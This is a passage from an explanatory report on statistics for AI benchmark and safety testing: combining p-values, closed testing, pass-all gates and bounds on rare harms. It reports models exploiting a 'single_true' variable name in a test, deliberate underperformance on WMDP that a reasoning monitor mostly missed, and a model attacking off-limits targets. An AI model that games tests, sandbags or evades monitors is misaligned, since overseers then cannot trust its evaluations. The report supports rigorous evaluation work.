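| Grouping | One p-value per benchmark, after merging three that share questions |
| Reference values | The original model's results on the same items |
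| Direction | One-sided, for a decline |
| Combination rule | Fisher's method, with simulated p-values because the counts are discrete |
| Weights | None |
| False alarm rate | 5% |
| If the test rejects | Delay the release, find the benchmarks responsible and retest them on new items |
| If the test does not reject | Release only if every decline is also demonstrably within its margin |

The last row is easy to forget, but without it the developer may treat a non-significant result as permission to release, even if the suite was too small to detect a serious decline. The plan should also cover benchmarks that fail to run. If the developer can leave out a benchmark because of a technical fault, someone independent should confirm the fault without seeing the score.

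Hemerik warns that choosing the significance level after seeing the p-values can invalidate a test. The usual 5% may also be too lenient for a safety claim. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A test with no harmful responses must then be 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, the evaluator needs 915 prompts with no harmful responses.

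Developers often check the same benchmarks throughout training and choose the version that scores best. A plan written just before the final test doesn't remove the effect of that choice on the results. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test items under controlled access, so that the final test would use data that nobody had used for development.

### Adding or dropping benchmarks afterwards

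Suppose five independent benchmarks give p-values of 0.03, 0.08, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.85. Fisher's method combines them into 0.083. If the evaluator drops the last benchmark, the combined p-value falls to 0.038, and if they drop the last two, it falls to 0.018. Each omission may have a plausible excuse, such as noisy scoring or an outdated topic, but the evaluator would probably not have looked for one if the result had been favourable.

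If ten benchmarks are independent and every null hypothesis is true, dropping the largest p-value raises the false alarm rate of Fisher's method from 5% to about 8.5%. Dropping the three largest raises it to about 19%, or to about 30% with Stouffer's method. Adding benchmarks until the combined result becomes significant also raises the false alarm rate, because each addition is another chance for a false alarm. In an all-must-pass test, dropping a single failed benchmark can change the overall result from fail to pass.

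The number of thresholds a model exceeds depends just as much on which tests are included. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may have become too good for them to be informative. Without those two, Astra would have exceeded one threshold out of two instead of three out of four.

Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to drop a benchmark. OpenAI retired a test in which the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know how many would bind, but a variable name in the test environment included "single_true", and some early versions of the model used this clue. OpenAI had been working on replacements before it tested Astra, and it published the results of the retired tests one last time. Astra was below every Critical threshold in both the old set and the new one, so the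 change did not affect the conclusion. Evaluators who combine p-values can do the same by reporting the combined p-value for the planned suite first and the one for the revised suite beside it.

### Finding the benchmarks responsible

Closed testing can identify which benchmarks caused a rejection while keeping the chance of wrongly naming even one benchmark at 5% or less. The evaluator applies a combined test to every possible group of benchmarks, including each one alone, and rejects the null for a benchmark only if every group that includes it has a significant result.

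The three-benchmark suite from the first section has seven possible groups, and Fisher's method gives these results if the benchmarks are independent:

| Group | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pass rate, judge score and time | 0.007 |
| Pass rate and judge score | 0.009 |
| Pass rate and time | 0.026 |
| Judge score and time | 0.026 |
| Pass rate alone | 0.034 |
| Judge score alone | 0.034 |
| Time alone | 0.12 |

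The pass rate and the judge score each appear in four groups, and all of those groups are significant at the 0.05 level. The evaluator can therefore claim an improvement on both, but not on completion time. Under the Bonferroni rule, the evaluator could not have claimed either improvement.

To see why closed testing controls errors, suppose the nulls for the pass rate and the judge score are both true. The evaluator can wrongly reject either only if the test on exactly that pair is significant, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same argument works for any other set of true nulls, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which nulls are true.

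Closed testing can show that several benchmarks improved without showing which ones. Suppose the three p-values were 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. Fisher's method gives 0.018 for all three together and less than 0.05 for every pair, but no benchmark is significant alone. Since every pair includes at least one real improvement, at most one of the three nulls can be true. The evaluator can claim that at least two benchmarks improved, but not which two.

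The number of groups roughly doubles with each additional benchmark, so ten benchmarks have 1,023 groups, which a computer can test almost instantly. Each group's test must be valid for any dependence between its benchmarks. If the dependence is unknown, the evaluator can test every group with the Bonferroni rule. Hemerik proves that closed testing then rejects the same individual nulls as Holm's method, so the evaluator can use Holm's method instead of testing all the groups.

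### What a non-rejection does not show

A large combined p-value can mean that the null is true, that the benchmark suite is too small, or that the combination rule is a poor match for the real effect. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present a method for deciding how many practice answers a language model should generate for each question during training. Their theory assumes that an answer's reward is uncorrelated with the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly the answer's probability depends on the model's parameters. They treated a large combined p-value as support for this null.

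To check the assumption that the correlation is zero on every question, they generated 16 answers to each of 600 questions and tested the correlation on each question separately. They then combined the 600 p-values with Fisher's method at three points in training. The combined p-values were 0.73, 0.11 and 0.22, and they concluded that this "supports our assumption".

How much support it provides depends on the test's power. By an approximate calculation, Fisher's method would detect a true correlation about 70% of the time if it were 0.10 on every question, but only about 14% of the time if it were 0.05 on every question. These figures may be too high, because the correlation is undefined when all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, and Nguyen and colleagues do not explain how they handled such questions.

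Stouffer's method with signed z-scores would detect a shared correlation of 0.05 more than 99% of the time. However, it could miss correlations that were positive on some questions and negative on others. A confidence interval for the average correlation would have been more informative than either test. With this much data, the standard error of that average would be about 0.011, so readers could judge whether any remaining correlation was large enough to matter.

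### Clean results and rare harms

Similarly, a harm that no test produced can still occur. If a model gives no harmful responses in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is about 1%, because a model with that rate would give no harmful responses only 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, of the time. After n trials without a harmful response, the bound is approximately 3/n. A model with a harm rate just under 1% could produce nearly 10,000 harmful responses to a million similar requests.

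Combining clean results from several benchmarks lowers the upper bound on their average harm rate, but not on the highest individual rate. If five benchmarks each have 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the average is about 0.2%, but the results are consistent with a rate of nearly 1% on one benchmark and zero on the other four. An evaluator worried about one particular harm therefore gains nothing from clean results on benchmarks for other harms.

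The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 prompts are ten variants of each of 30 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The prompts then provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur warns that a red-teamer who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last response, has run one trial rather than 100.

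A clean result can be strong evidence that one model is better than another but weak evidence that it is safe. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking tasks and planted off-limits targets nearby. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these targets in 55.4% of trials and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary, since the test covered only two kinds of target in an unusual setting.

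### Planning an all-must-pass gate

An all-must-pass test limits the risk of clearing an unsafe model, but it can easily block a safe one. If ten independent benchmarks each have 90% power to show that a safe model is within its limit, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To get 90% power overall, each benchmark needs about 99% power (0.9^(1/10)).

| Benchmarks | Chance that all pass, with 90% power each | Power each needs for 90% overall | Extra items per benchmark |
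|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 73% | 96.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 59% | 97.9% | 58% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% | 83% |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% | 106% |

The last column assumes normal test statistics and a 5% significance level. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model, with flips on 8% of items, and wants to show that any decline is less than 1 percentage point. If there is no real decline, a single benchmark needs about 6,900 items for 90% power. For a 90% chance that all ten benchmarks in a gate pass, each needs about 12,500 items, more than MMLU-Pro contains. If the results are positively dependent, the chance that all ten pass is higher than in the table, but the developer shouldn't rely on this without evidence of the dependence.

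Developers who can't use that many items may want to allow retests. If a model fails one benchmark and the developer accepts a pass on a second set of items, the risk of wrongly clearing it on that benchmark rises from 5% to almost 10%. Testing at the 2.5% level on each attempt keeps the total risk at or below 5%. Accepting nine passes out of ten would raise the chance of clearing a safe model from 35% to 74%, but it would let through a model that was clearly dangerous on the one it failed. It is better to limit the gate to benchmarks where a failure should stop the release, and report the others separately.

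### Errors that affect the whole suite

A combined test accounts for chance variation, but not for benchmarks that measure the wrong thing. One cause is contamination, where a model has already seen the test items or their solutions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had memorized from the following year. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

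Testers who don't elicit a model's best performance underestimate what it can do, and adding items doesn't help if they use the same poor prompts throughout. Kaur recommends a positive control, running the procedure on a model known to have the capability. Suppose testers succeed with 90% of capable models but also get apparent successes from 85% of incapable ones. A failure is then only 1.5 times as likely with an incapable model as with a capable one (15% versus 10%), so it is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

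A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If the safety limit were 75%, a score of 68.9% on 400 questions would give a p-value of about 0.002 against the hypothesis that the model's accuracy is at or above the limit. A model that did this on every benchmark could easily pass a safety check that requires it to be under the limit on all of them. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions on which it had underperformed. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it hides its abilities on its own.

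Even an honest and well-prompted model can pass a suite that misses the hazard. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to real attacks. But evaluators can't use a clean result on test prompts to bound the harm rate in use unless they can justify a link between the two.

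Any of these problems can bias every benchmark in the same direction, as in the earlier example of a prompt format that suited the new model. A larger suite then makes the combined p-value more misleading, because a bias of b in every z-score raises Stouffer's Z by b√k for k benchmarks. A bias of 0.3 standard errors, for example, is about two-thirds of a percentage point on a benchmark of 500 items. With that bias, if the model's true score equals the reference value on every benchmark and the benchmarks are independent, the false alarm rate is 9% with one benchmark and 91% with 100. A typical combined p-value with 100 benchmarks would be about 0.001.

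Correcting for correlation does not solve this, because a fixed bias shifts the average of the z-scores without making them more variable. The all-must-pass test is less vulnerable. With the same bias, its false alarm rate is at most 9% regardless of the number of benchmarks, because a model can wrongly pass only if there is a false alarm on the benchmark where it falls short.

Evaluators who can't rule out a shared bias can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. For the earlier suite with p-values of 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.30, a bias of 0.55 standard errors on each benchmark would lower Stouffer's p-value from 0.05 to 0.003. If the same combined p-value came from 100 benchmarks, a bias of 0.11 standard errors on each would be enough.
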